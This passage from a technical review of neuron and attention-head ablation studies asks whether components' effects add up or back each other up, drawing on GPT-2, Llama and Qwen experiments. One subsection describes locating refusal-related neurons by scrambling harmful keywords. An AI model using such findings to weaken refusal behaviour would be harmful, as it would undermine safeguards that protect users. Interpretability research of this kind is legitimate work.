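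Whether this happened depends on which standard deviation the study used. Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which describes the method in more detail, calls it the "pooled standard deviation". This could mean the standard deviation of the activations themselves, in which case the problem would largely disappear. But the procedure keeps a running variance only for the changes, which suggests that the denominator of $d$ is their standard deviation. Recomputing the ratios from the average changes would show whether the problem occurred.

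Even if the changes are subadditive, saturation could be the cause. The autoencoder sets every feature outside the top 32 to 0, and an activation that has reached 0 can't fall further. If each of two ablations alone reduces a feature's activation by 60%, the joint reduction is at most 100%, so the ratio is at most 0.83. Saturation is a serious possibility because about 80% of the effects in the circuit-tracing study of the same model and cells were reductions. Measuring the layer-17 signal before the autoencoder applies its cutoff would test for it.

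Serial dependence is at least as plausible, because the features in each triple came from successive layers. In Kendiukhov's circuit tracing, ablating a DNA damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a DNA damage feature in layer 5 ($d = -3.84$), and ablating the layer-5 feature reduced a cell division feature in layer 17 ($d = -2.66$). If the first ablation already silences the layer-5 feature, ablating it too adds little. In that case the two features form a chain rather than carrying separate copies of the information. Testing features from the same layer would rule this out, because they cannot drive one another.

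If redundancy explained the ratios, the one mixed triple should have a higher ratio than the others, since features from different processes should share less information. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the others' average of 0.59. This is only weak evidence against redundancy, because the circuit tracing also found that DNA damage features drive cell division features, so the two processes are not independent in this model. A better control would use features with no measurable effect on one another and no biological process in common. If their ratios were also close to 0.71 and 0.58, the measure itself would be the most likely cause.

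## What pair and subset ablations of neurons have found

In experiments, ablating several language-model neurons together has caused nearly additive damage for some groups and strongly superadditive damage for others. The experiments differ in how the neurons were chosen, what replaced their activations and how the damage was measured, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### All subsets of 12 neurons

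The effects of the capital-city neurons that Yavuz picked in Qwen3-0.6B are almost perfectly additive. For each of 10 questions, he zeroed every subset of the 12 neurons and compared the fall in the logit difference with the sum of the falls from zeroing each of the subset's neurons alone. The sums explained 99% of the variation between subsets and matched the measured effects without rescaling (slope 1.00). No pair interacted beyond his threshold. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the logit difference by 24% on 10 new questions, compared with 27% on the original 10.

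This additivity reveals little about how the model recalls capitals, since the neurons supply a nearly constant signal. The effects may also be additive partly because they are small. Removing all 12 neurons reduces the logit difference by only about a quarter, and small changes to the input of any smooth function have roughly additive effects.

Yavuz's other experiment makes larger changes and uses questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba (the bridge) before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly with a logit difference of at least 1 between the answer and the bridge. This left 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B.

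Yavuz patched neurons by running the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copying the activations of selected neurons at the last token, and inserting them while the model answered the full question. For each question, he used a gradient estimate to shortlist 300 neurons and patched each one separately. He then chose 12 as before, half by measured effect and half by the estimate. Patching all 12 made the model prefer the bridge to the answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

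Yavuz then patched all 4,095 non-empty subsets of each group. The R² values and slopes below are medians across questions.

| Model | R² of the additive fit | Slope | Pairs beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

The last column suggests that nearly all the pairs are additive, but the slopes show that the groups are subadditive. Both can be true because the threshold for flagging a pair is high. If the earlier formula for groups of equal neurons holds, a slope of 0.8 requires a synergy ratio of only about 0.97 for each pair. Each interaction would then be about 1% of the whole group's effect, and Yavuz's threshold is at least 5%, so no pair would be flagged. The ratio for all 12 neurons would still be about 0.63.

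Dependence between layers could cause this pattern. Patching an early neuron pushes the later layers towards the state they have for the first-step question. A later neuron in the group may then already be near its patched value, so patching it too adds less. Measurement noise could also cause the pattern. These runs used bfloat16, and choosing neurons for their large measured effects tends to pick out those whose effects the noise exaggerated. If the exaggeration persists when the subsets are measured, the sum of the single effects is too large and the slope falls below 1.

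The ranking of subsets by effect barely changed when Yavuz rephrased a question, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 in all three models. The groups' median effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the original logit difference on their own question, but only 0.09 to 0.18 times when Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different question, using that question's own first step.

Part of the effect is still a general disruption. Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question with a different bridge lowered the logit difference by 85% to 92%. The additive fits therefore describe a mixture of removing information about the answer and adding information about the bridge.

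Yavuz does not report synergy ratios or build triples greedily from the best pairs. The closest experiment of that kind is Kendiukhov's test of eight triples in Geneformer, which used autoencoder features instead of neurons. But Yavuz did measure every pair and triple in his 32 two-step groups (2,112 pairs and 7,040 triples). He has published the saved results, so anyone could calculate the ratios without more ablations.

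### Different subsets that change the same answer

In Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons, patching four was enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question in Qwen, compared with eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all the questions whose answers changed, the smallest number that was enough had a median of four in Qwen and two in the other models.

Yavuz often found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the answer when patched alone. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. It is closer to the reverse of backup redundancy, where either subset could do the other's work, so patching only one would leave the answer intact.

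Additive effects can produce this result when the total effect is large relative to the original logit difference. Suppose the difference is 2 and each of 12 neurons lowers it by 0.4 when patched. Any six of them together lower it by 2.4, so either half of the group can change the answer. If the difference were 4, changing the answer would take 11 neurons, and two subsets that large would have to overlap. The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast may not hold in new data.

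### Six neurons that follow "an"

In English, the word after "an" almost always begins with a vowel sound. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow this rule, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but with the six neurons ablated it predicts "crucial".

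They grouped neurons without first choosing a behaviour to study. For each of 10 million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction, and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide this network of links into groups, which they call communities.

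A community had to pass three tests on new prompts, all based on zero ablation and KL divergence from the intact model. Removing the community had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Removing the other MLP neurons in its layers while keeping the community had to cause a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing both had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, to show that the MLPs in those layers mattered. A few neurons that score highly on more than 20% of prompts stayed active whenever the other neurons were removed.

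On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers except these six and four always-active neurons gave a median of only 0.053. Removing the six as well raised it to 3.15, which is still less than removing the six alone. So when the six are gone, the other neurons on balance make the prediction worse rather than backing them up.

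Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the community on 100 prompts where it had passed the tests. They started from a model in which all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-active ones, were set to zero, so the divergence was 0.06 even with all six members present. Removing any one member left it between 0.06 and 0.07. The most damaging pair to remove was the neurons in layers 14 and 5.

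| Neurons removed | KL divergence | Damage above the starting point | Lowest possible synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 14 |
| Layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 35 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.50 | 37 |

The last column allows for rounding. A starting value of 0.06 could be as low as 0.055, and a value of 0.07 after a single removal could be as high as 0.075, so the damage from each single removal is at most 0.02. These damages could also be 0, in which case the ratios have no upper limit.

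For small additive changes to the logits, the curvature of KL divergence alone can raise the ratio to at most 2 for a pair, 3 for a triple and 6 for all six neurons. These limits assume that the divergence starts at 0. If the other missing neurons have already shifted the logits, removing one neuron in the group could partly reverse that shift, making the damage measured from removing it alone misleadingly small.

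A different bound takes account of the starting point. For small changes, the square root of the KL divergence behaves like a length, so if the effects of two groups $A$ and $B$ add exactly, the triangle inequality gives

$\sqrt{K_{AB}} \le \sqrt{K_A} + \sqrt{K_B} + \sqrt{K_0}$

where $K_A$, $K_B$ and $K_{AB}$ are the divergences after removing $A$, $B$ or both, and $K_0$ is the starting divergence. Let $A$ be the neurons in layers 14 and 5, and $B$ the other four. Removing $A$ gives 0.65 and removing $B$ gives only 0.07. Even with rounding, additive effects could then raise the joint divergence to no more than 1.8, but Shilov and colleagues measured 4.56. The small-change curvature of KL divergence therefore cannot explain the damage.

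### Additive votes or backup?

But a divergence of 4.56 is not a small change, and the exact formula can give much larger ratios when a model is confident. The six neurons could still be additive if each contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds that the next word begins with a vowel sound. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities, so they play the same role as the logit difference in a two-way choice.

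Suppose the log-odds are −4.5 without the community. The neuron in layer 14 adds 4.6, the one in layer 5 adds 4.5, the one in layer 12 adds 2.2, and the other three add 2.5 between them. With all six present, the log-odds are 9.3. If removals leave log-odds of $m$ and do not change the relative probabilities of words within each class, the divergence is approximately

$0.06 + \ln(1 + e^{-m})$

This simple model reproduces the published averages closely.

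| Neurons removed | Measured divergence | Divergence with additive votes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 or layer 5 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Any other single neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | 0.17 |
| All except 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.57 |

The close match shows that backup isn't needed to explain these results. In the model, removing the layer-14 neuron always lowers the log-odds by 4.6. This barely lowers the probability when the log-odds start at 9.3, but lowers it sharply when other neurons are already missing. The match doesn't prove additivity, because the model's five numbers were chosen to fit these results.

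Log-odds of 9.3 mean that the model gives words beginning with a consonant sound a probability of about 1 in 11,000 after "an", which is plausible for a rule with so few exceptions. Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons' behavior as "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly substitute for one another. This description fits additive redundancy at least as well as backup redundancy.

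Their results for copying a word from earlier in a text look very different. That community has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, and removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six can't make up for the loss. If the model was nearly certain of the right word before the ablation, a divergence of 7.37 means that the word's probability falls to about 0.0006.

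Both communities went through the same selection, intervention and measurement, so these choices alone cannot explain the contrast. Neuron communities therefore differ in how well they tolerate the loss of one member. One community may have backups that the other lacks, but a community whose neurons' effects simply add up is also fragile if one member contributes more than the whole margin.

### Pair tests on refusal neurons

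*Perturbation Probing* looks for neurons that influence whether a model refuses or complies. It measures this with a logit gap, the average logit of words that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure". The researchers scrambled letters in harmful keywords and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. They ranked the neurons by this change multiplied by the neuron's direct effect on the logit gap.

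They then zeroed all 105 pairs among the top 15 neurons in each of four models. Their error measure is the size of the interaction term divided by the size of the joint effect:

$\epsilon = \dfrac{|I(i,j)|}{|D(i,j)|} = \left|1 - \dfrac{1}{R(i,j)}\right|$

An error of 0.02 therefore corresponds to a synergy ratio of 0.98 or 1.02. The absolute value hides which of the two it is.

| Model | Mean error, same layer | Mean error, different layers | Matching ratios, different layers |
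|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.97 or 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 | 0.79 or 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 | 0.74 | Too noisy |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.89 | Too noisy |

In the last two models, the single effects were too small to distinguish from noise. The Qwen3-4B pairs look nearly additive, but the averages include only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5. If one neuron has an effect of 1 and its partner has an effect of 0.02 that depends completely on the first, the joint effect is 1 and the error is 0.02. The low average therefore rules out interactions that are large relative to the joint effect, but not dependence or backup among the weaker neurons.

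*Perturbation Probing* argues that the effects of ablating neurons in the same layer must add exactly, because ablating one leaves the other's activation unchanged. This holds only if everything after the layer responds linearly. Seven of the 15 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in the last layer, which is followed only by the final normalisation, so their low error is unsurprising. The error is larger for neurons in different layers, so they could interact substantially in either direction.

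The researchers also tested pairs of neurons from different layers, 184 pairs from the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 from the top 20 in Qwen3-4B. They added up the interaction terms for each prompt and correlated the totals with what the single-neuron effects had left unexplained. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, which they interpret as a sign that the interactions are noise. With only 16 prompts, however, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The correlation also does not measure the size of the interactions. If each pair had a large interaction that was the same on every prompt, the total would not vary, so it could not correlate with the unexplained part.

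### Neuron groups in GPT-2 small's last MLP

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) sorts 20 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small into three tiers by how often they fire when one of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active. The five core neurons almost always fire with it and push the prediction towards common words such as "the". Ten differentiators suppress wrong candidates, and five specialists respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph.

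Balogh zeroed each tier separately, then all three together, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. He measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct token, so a higher value means worse predictions.

| Neurons zeroed | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core (5) | +0.2% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Differentiators (10) | +1.3% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
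| Specialists (5) | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All 20 | +2.1% | 1.6% to 2.5% |

The separate changes sum to 1.2%, and the joint change is 0.9 percentage points larger, or about 1.7 times their sum. The damage is probably superadditive, but the published intervals can't establish this. All four runs used the same text, so their errors are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval for the gap of about 0.2 to 1.6 points, which excludes 0. Combining the extremes of every interval instead gives a range of −0.4 to 2.1 points. Balogh could settle the question by computing the gap in each bootstrap sample.

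Even a real gap would not be evidence of backup, because no component here can take over from another. All 20 neurons are in the same layer, so zeroing some cannot change the activations of the others, and no attention head or MLP comes afterwards. Only the final normalisation and the conversion of logits into probabilities remain, so any superadditivity must come from rescaling or from the curvature of the loss.

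The averages also hide variation between tokens. For each token, Balogh counts how many of seven other neurons are active. These seven usually fire together on ordinary text. Zeroing the core raises perplexity by 2.4% where few of the seven fire, but lowers it by 0.4% where most of them do. Two tiers could therefore interact strongly on some tokens and still look additive on average.

Testing the individual neurons in the core would be a useful next step. They fire on nearly the same tokens and promote the same words, so they meet two of the conditions for additive redundancy. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) found that zeroing neuron 2123 alone changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, while removing the entire MLP raises it by 16.9%. The neuron therefore matters little by itself, but without pair ablations we can't tell whether the other core neurons compensate for it.

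### Why the studies disagree

The results line up closely with the choice of output measure.

| Experiment | How the neurons were chosen | Measure | Joint effect compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz, capital cities | Large effects when zeroed alone | Logit difference | Equal |
| Yavuz, two-step questions | Large effects when patched alone | Logit difference | Lower, with slopes of about 0.8 |
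| *Perturbation Probing*, Qwen3-4B | Direct push on the refusal logits | Logit gap | Within about 3% on average |
| Shilov and colleagues, "an" | High scores on the same prompts | KL divergence | At least 14 times as large for the worst pair |
| Balogh | Firing with neuron 2123 | Perplexity | Probably higher, with a ratio of about 1.7 |

No experiment that measured logits found clear superadditivity, but both experiments with a nonlinear measure found some sign of it. The difference in measures alone could produce this contrast. For example, Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons have a ratio of 1 by logit difference, but KL divergence would give them a ratio of 12 if their effects on the logits were equal, small and in the same direction.

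The choice of neurons pushes the results in the same direction. Yavuz mostly chose neurons that matter when changed alone, which tends to exclude neurons whose loss another neuron can compensate for. *Perturbation Probing* favours neurons that write directly to the output. The refusal neurons it lists in Qwen3-4B are all in the last eight of 36 layers, where few later components could respond to their loss. Shilov and colleagues instead grouped neurons that score highly on the same prompts, which made them more likely to find several neurons with the same function.

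Gong and colleagues found that ablating three name-copying attention heads in GPT-2 small together with their eight known backups did 4.6 times as much damage as ablating the three alone. A study that selected heads by their individual effects could easily have ablated only those three and measured much less damage.

Differences in the intervention are harder to assess. Li and Subramani found that zero and mean ablation largely agree for whole neuron circuits, but none of these experiments compares interactions under different replacements. Shilov and colleagues also removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the community's layers before testing its members. This eliminated any backup among those neurons, which could make the members look more important than they are in the intact model. Yavuz left the other neurons in place, so they could compensate in every run.

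The quickest way to distinguish these explanations would be to repeat the 64 ablations of the "an" community and record the log-odds of a vowel sound as well as the KL divergence. If each neuron's contribution to the log-odds stays the same regardless of which others are ablated, their effects are additive. If the contributions grow as more neurons are ablated, some of the remaining neurons or the components after them are compensating. Recording the remaining neurons' activations in the same runs would show whether the compensation comes from those neurons or from later components.

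## Compensation among attention heads and layers

None of the neuron experiments that measured logits found clear superadditive damage, but one group of attention heads in GPT-2 small does show it. Ablating these heads together causes nearly twice the total damage of ablating each one alone. This damage is measured by logit difference, so the curvature of probabilities or KL divergence can't be the cause.

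### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues mapped the circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit has 26 heads and completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the wrong one is the repeated subject, "John". Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads pass this to the name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name.

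L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0. The three primary name movers are L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0. When the original researchers ablated all three, the model still preferred "Mary", so they looked for heads that had a direct effect on the logit difference after the ablation. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* points out that the researchers described this choice as arbitrary and that only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

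Gong and colleagues zeroed the two groups separately and together. The intact logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The excess damage comes from the interaction between the groups. Ablating the backups reduces the model's preference for "Mary" by 0.30 when the primaries are intact but by 1.02 when they are ablated, an interaction of 0.72. Neither group is superadditive by itself, so a pair scan of the primaries alone would probably find nothing unusual. Even with all eleven heads ablated, the model keeps about half of its preference for "Mary".

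Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The "everything else" row below is the rest of that difference, which comes mainly from the MLPs and embeddings.

| Source | Intact model | Primaries ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primaries | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
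| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

When the primaries are ablated, the rest of the model makes up for 89% of their contribution. The eight backups account for only about half of this compensation. The other half comes from heads that, on balance, worked against the right answer before the ablation and stopped doing so afterward. The negative name mover L10H7 is probably responsible for much of that half. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablating this head raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the primaries are ablated.

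### The Hydra effect and self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a much larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. A later attention layer often responded by contributing more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for it to learn backups.

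Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair occurred throughout but was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overshot, leaving the correct token with a higher logit than before the ablation. Besides the LayerNorm rescaling described earlier, they identified a mechanism they call anti-erasure. A small set of neurons normally cancels part of the head's output. When that output is missing, these neurons cancel less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

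In pair tests of neurons, anti-erasure can make a neuron look like a backup for a head it normally opposes. Ablating such a neuron alone improves the output, so its single damage is negative. Once the head is ablated, the neuron has less to oppose, so ablating the neuron improves the output less. The interaction term is therefore positive, as it would be for a backup, even though the neuron never performs the head's function.

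### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues start from a primary set $S$ that the researcher supplies and look for components that matter more once $S$ is gone. For each candidate $u$, they measure the change in all the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_u$, and the change from ablating it after $S$, $\delta z_{u \mid S}$. The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

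$G_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$

where $\mathcal{E}(v)$ is the average of $v^\top F v$ over prompts and $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the intact model. Subtracting the second term removes whatever importance the component already had. The method needs about two runs per candidate and no gradients or correct answers.

Their proof that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup uses a simple construction. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

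$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,]\,w$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is a fixed direction in the logits. While $q$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is 0. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Once $q$ is 0, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes $w$ while ablating $n$ still has no effect. The growth score therefore separates the two.

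Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not primaries. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest.

| Score | Model state | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect, without subtraction | Primaries ablated | 0.758 |
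| Growth, counting pair interactions only | Both | 0.927 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation of output sizes with the primaries | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Pair interactions alone give almost the same ranking as the full score, so higher-order interactions add little in this circuit. The last two rows show that a researcher who already knows the primaries, or how they work, can find most of the backups without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that treat each component separately.

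An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive when only 8 of 141 candidates are documented backups. Only four of those eight were among the top eight heads by growth. Some of the other four top heads may be real backups that the original study missed, since its list was partly arbitrary. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set, without using post-ablation measurements, from five heads that looked like weak name movers in the intact model. The growth score recovered this set with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

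They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random triples, they kept the 16 that best matched the primaries in depth, damage and overall effect on the output. Removing these triples gave an average AUC of about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to general damage.

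Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth score correlated positively with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads together with ten more chosen using the score. In every model, this did more damage than ablating the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. However, the best gradient method, which doesn't require removing any heads first, achieved an average factor of 6.9.

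### Interactions inside activation-patching estimates

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that interactions affect even the score of a single component. Removing a component from a normal run measures its effect while the rest of the model processes the normal prompt. Restoring it in a corrupted run measures its effect while the rest processes the corrupted prompt. The paper calls the difference between the two results INT:

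$\text{INT} = (\text{damage from removing } M) - (\text{gain from restoring } M)$

If everything that bypasses $M$ counts as a second component, INT is the interaction term with its sign reversed. An OR gate has an INT of −1 and an AND gate has one of +1. The paper also proves that

$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the outputs of $M$ and of its bypass between the two prompts, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the second derivatives of the output measure. INT is therefore 0 if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are similar.

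The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects how well the removal and restoration rankings agree. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation was 0.92 when the two names swapped places, but only 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained three different names, so that none was repeated. The values below come from 1,000 prompt pairs of the three-name kind.

| Head | Role | Damage from removing | Gain from restoring | INT |
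|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Primary name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Primary name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| L10H0 | Primary name mover | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

Restoring L9H9 alone recovers about 70% of the performance lost by ablating all 144 heads, yet removing it lowers performance only slightly. Removing L9H6 improves performance. Restoring a single S-inhibition or induction head helps little, but removing one does much more harm, as it would if these heads formed an AND gate.

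A negative INT does not identify a head's partner. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the damage from ablation changes by no more than 0.02 when the primaries are also ablated, even though all four have a negative INT, which suggests that they back up the primaries. Of the eight backups, L11H2 shows the largest change. It favours "John" in the intact model, and ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.36 before the primaries are ablated and lowers it by 0.24 afterwards.

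These results make the high recovery scores for conditional co-ablation harder to interpret. The results differ partly because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses the logit difference, while the growth score covers all the logits. Gong and colleagues found that, by their measure, less than 1% of each backup's effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore rank highly because its effect on other tokens grew. The replacement values also differ, although the recovery score stayed above 0.94 with all four that Gong and colleagues tried.

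Some heads in the same circuit also depend strongly on others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* tested 36 pairs, each an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information about the repeated name, and all 36 interactions were negative. For L8H6 and L5H5, the joint damage was 0.78 times the sum of the single damages. Each S-inhibition head also had a positive interaction with each negative name mover. This happens because the negative name movers do less harm when the S-inhibition signal is missing, so it isn't evidence of backup. For L8H6 and L10H7, the single damages were 1.21 and −1.25 and the interaction was 0.63, which makes the synergy ratio about −17.

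Across the whole model, dependence is stronger than backup. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which is 0.59 times the sum of the two separate drops and less than the drop from ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. A circuit can therefore contain superadditive groups and still be strongly subadditive with the rest of the model.

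### Early MLPs in the greater-than circuit

Neurons have most of their effect through MLPs, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also reports interactions between whole MLP layers. The task is to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The measure is the average logit of the correct endings minus the average logit of the others.

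Earlier work had described the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small as mostly a chain, in which each one uses the outputs of the previous ones. The exception was MLP2, which was not thought to rely on MLP1. In a chain, every interaction should be negative.

| Pair | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
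| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Four pairs fit the chain, but MLP2 has a positive interaction with both of its neighbours. Ablating MLP1 alone causes damage of 0.37 and ablating MLP2 alone causes 0.52, while ablating both causes 1.11, which is 1.24 times the sum of the separate effects. The signs are the same under both replacements, and the measure is linear in the logits, so this is better evidence of real superadditivity than the KL and perplexity results for neurons. However, each MLP ablation covers thousands of neurons, so the excess could come from a few interacting neurons or from very small interactions among many.

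### Groups of heads that support induction

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, also ablated groups of heads, but selected them without running the model. Wang scored every pair of heads by how well one head's output directions match the other's input directions, then grouped strongly matched heads into communities. One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

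To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again and recorded how much lower its loss was on the second copy. Wang then ablated heads by replacing each one's output with its average. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of this improvement, while ablating random groups of the same size removed 2% to 3%.

| Model | Five induction heads | Rest of the community | Whole community | Synergy ratio |
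|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 1.17 |

In Wang's numbers for this division of GPT-2 small, ablating the whole community destroys less than the sum of its parts. Wang writes that it destroys far more, and takes this as a sign of redundancy. His claim may still hold for a finer division, but it could hardly hold here, because the effects of the two parts sum to 134% and ablating the whole can destroy little more than 100%. Some dependence between the parts is also likely, since the rest of the community includes a previous-token head that feeds the induction heads.

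GPT-2 medium looks more like a case of backup. Removing its five induction heads has a 4.7% effect when the rest of the community is intact and an 18.0% effect when the rest has already been removed. But the measure is based on loss, which is a curved function of the logits, so additive effects on the logits could produce the same increase.

Wang's map also covers neurons, although he describes that part as largely untested. In GPT-2 small, he found 2,066 pairs in which the direction one neuron writes closely matches the direction a later neuron reads (an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5). These pairs are good candidates for ablation because the later neuron could respond to the loss of the earlier one. At the speed assumed for the pair scans above, testing all of them on 100 prompts would take about three and a half minutes.

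### Active compensation and passive overlap

Superadditive damage can arise in two ways. In active compensation, a later component changes its output when an earlier one is missing. In passive overlap, the remaining components' outputs don't change but are still enough to perform the task. The OR circuit described earlier is passive, because each neuron keeps an activation of 1 whether or not the other is present. The backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is also passive, because its activation stays the same and only the model's use of it changes. Neither the synergy ratio nor the growth score can distinguish active compensation from passive overlap.

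Freezing a possible backup's output can show whether the backup responds to the loss of the primary component. The researcher saves the backup's output from the intact run, ablates the primary component, and holds the backup at its saved output. Any damage beyond that from ablating the primary alone comes from preventing the backup's response. In the table, A is the primary component and B is the other. The active backup writes 0 when A is present and 1 when A is missing.

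| Circuit | Damage from A | Damage from B | Joint damage | B's output after A is ablated | Further damage from freezing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
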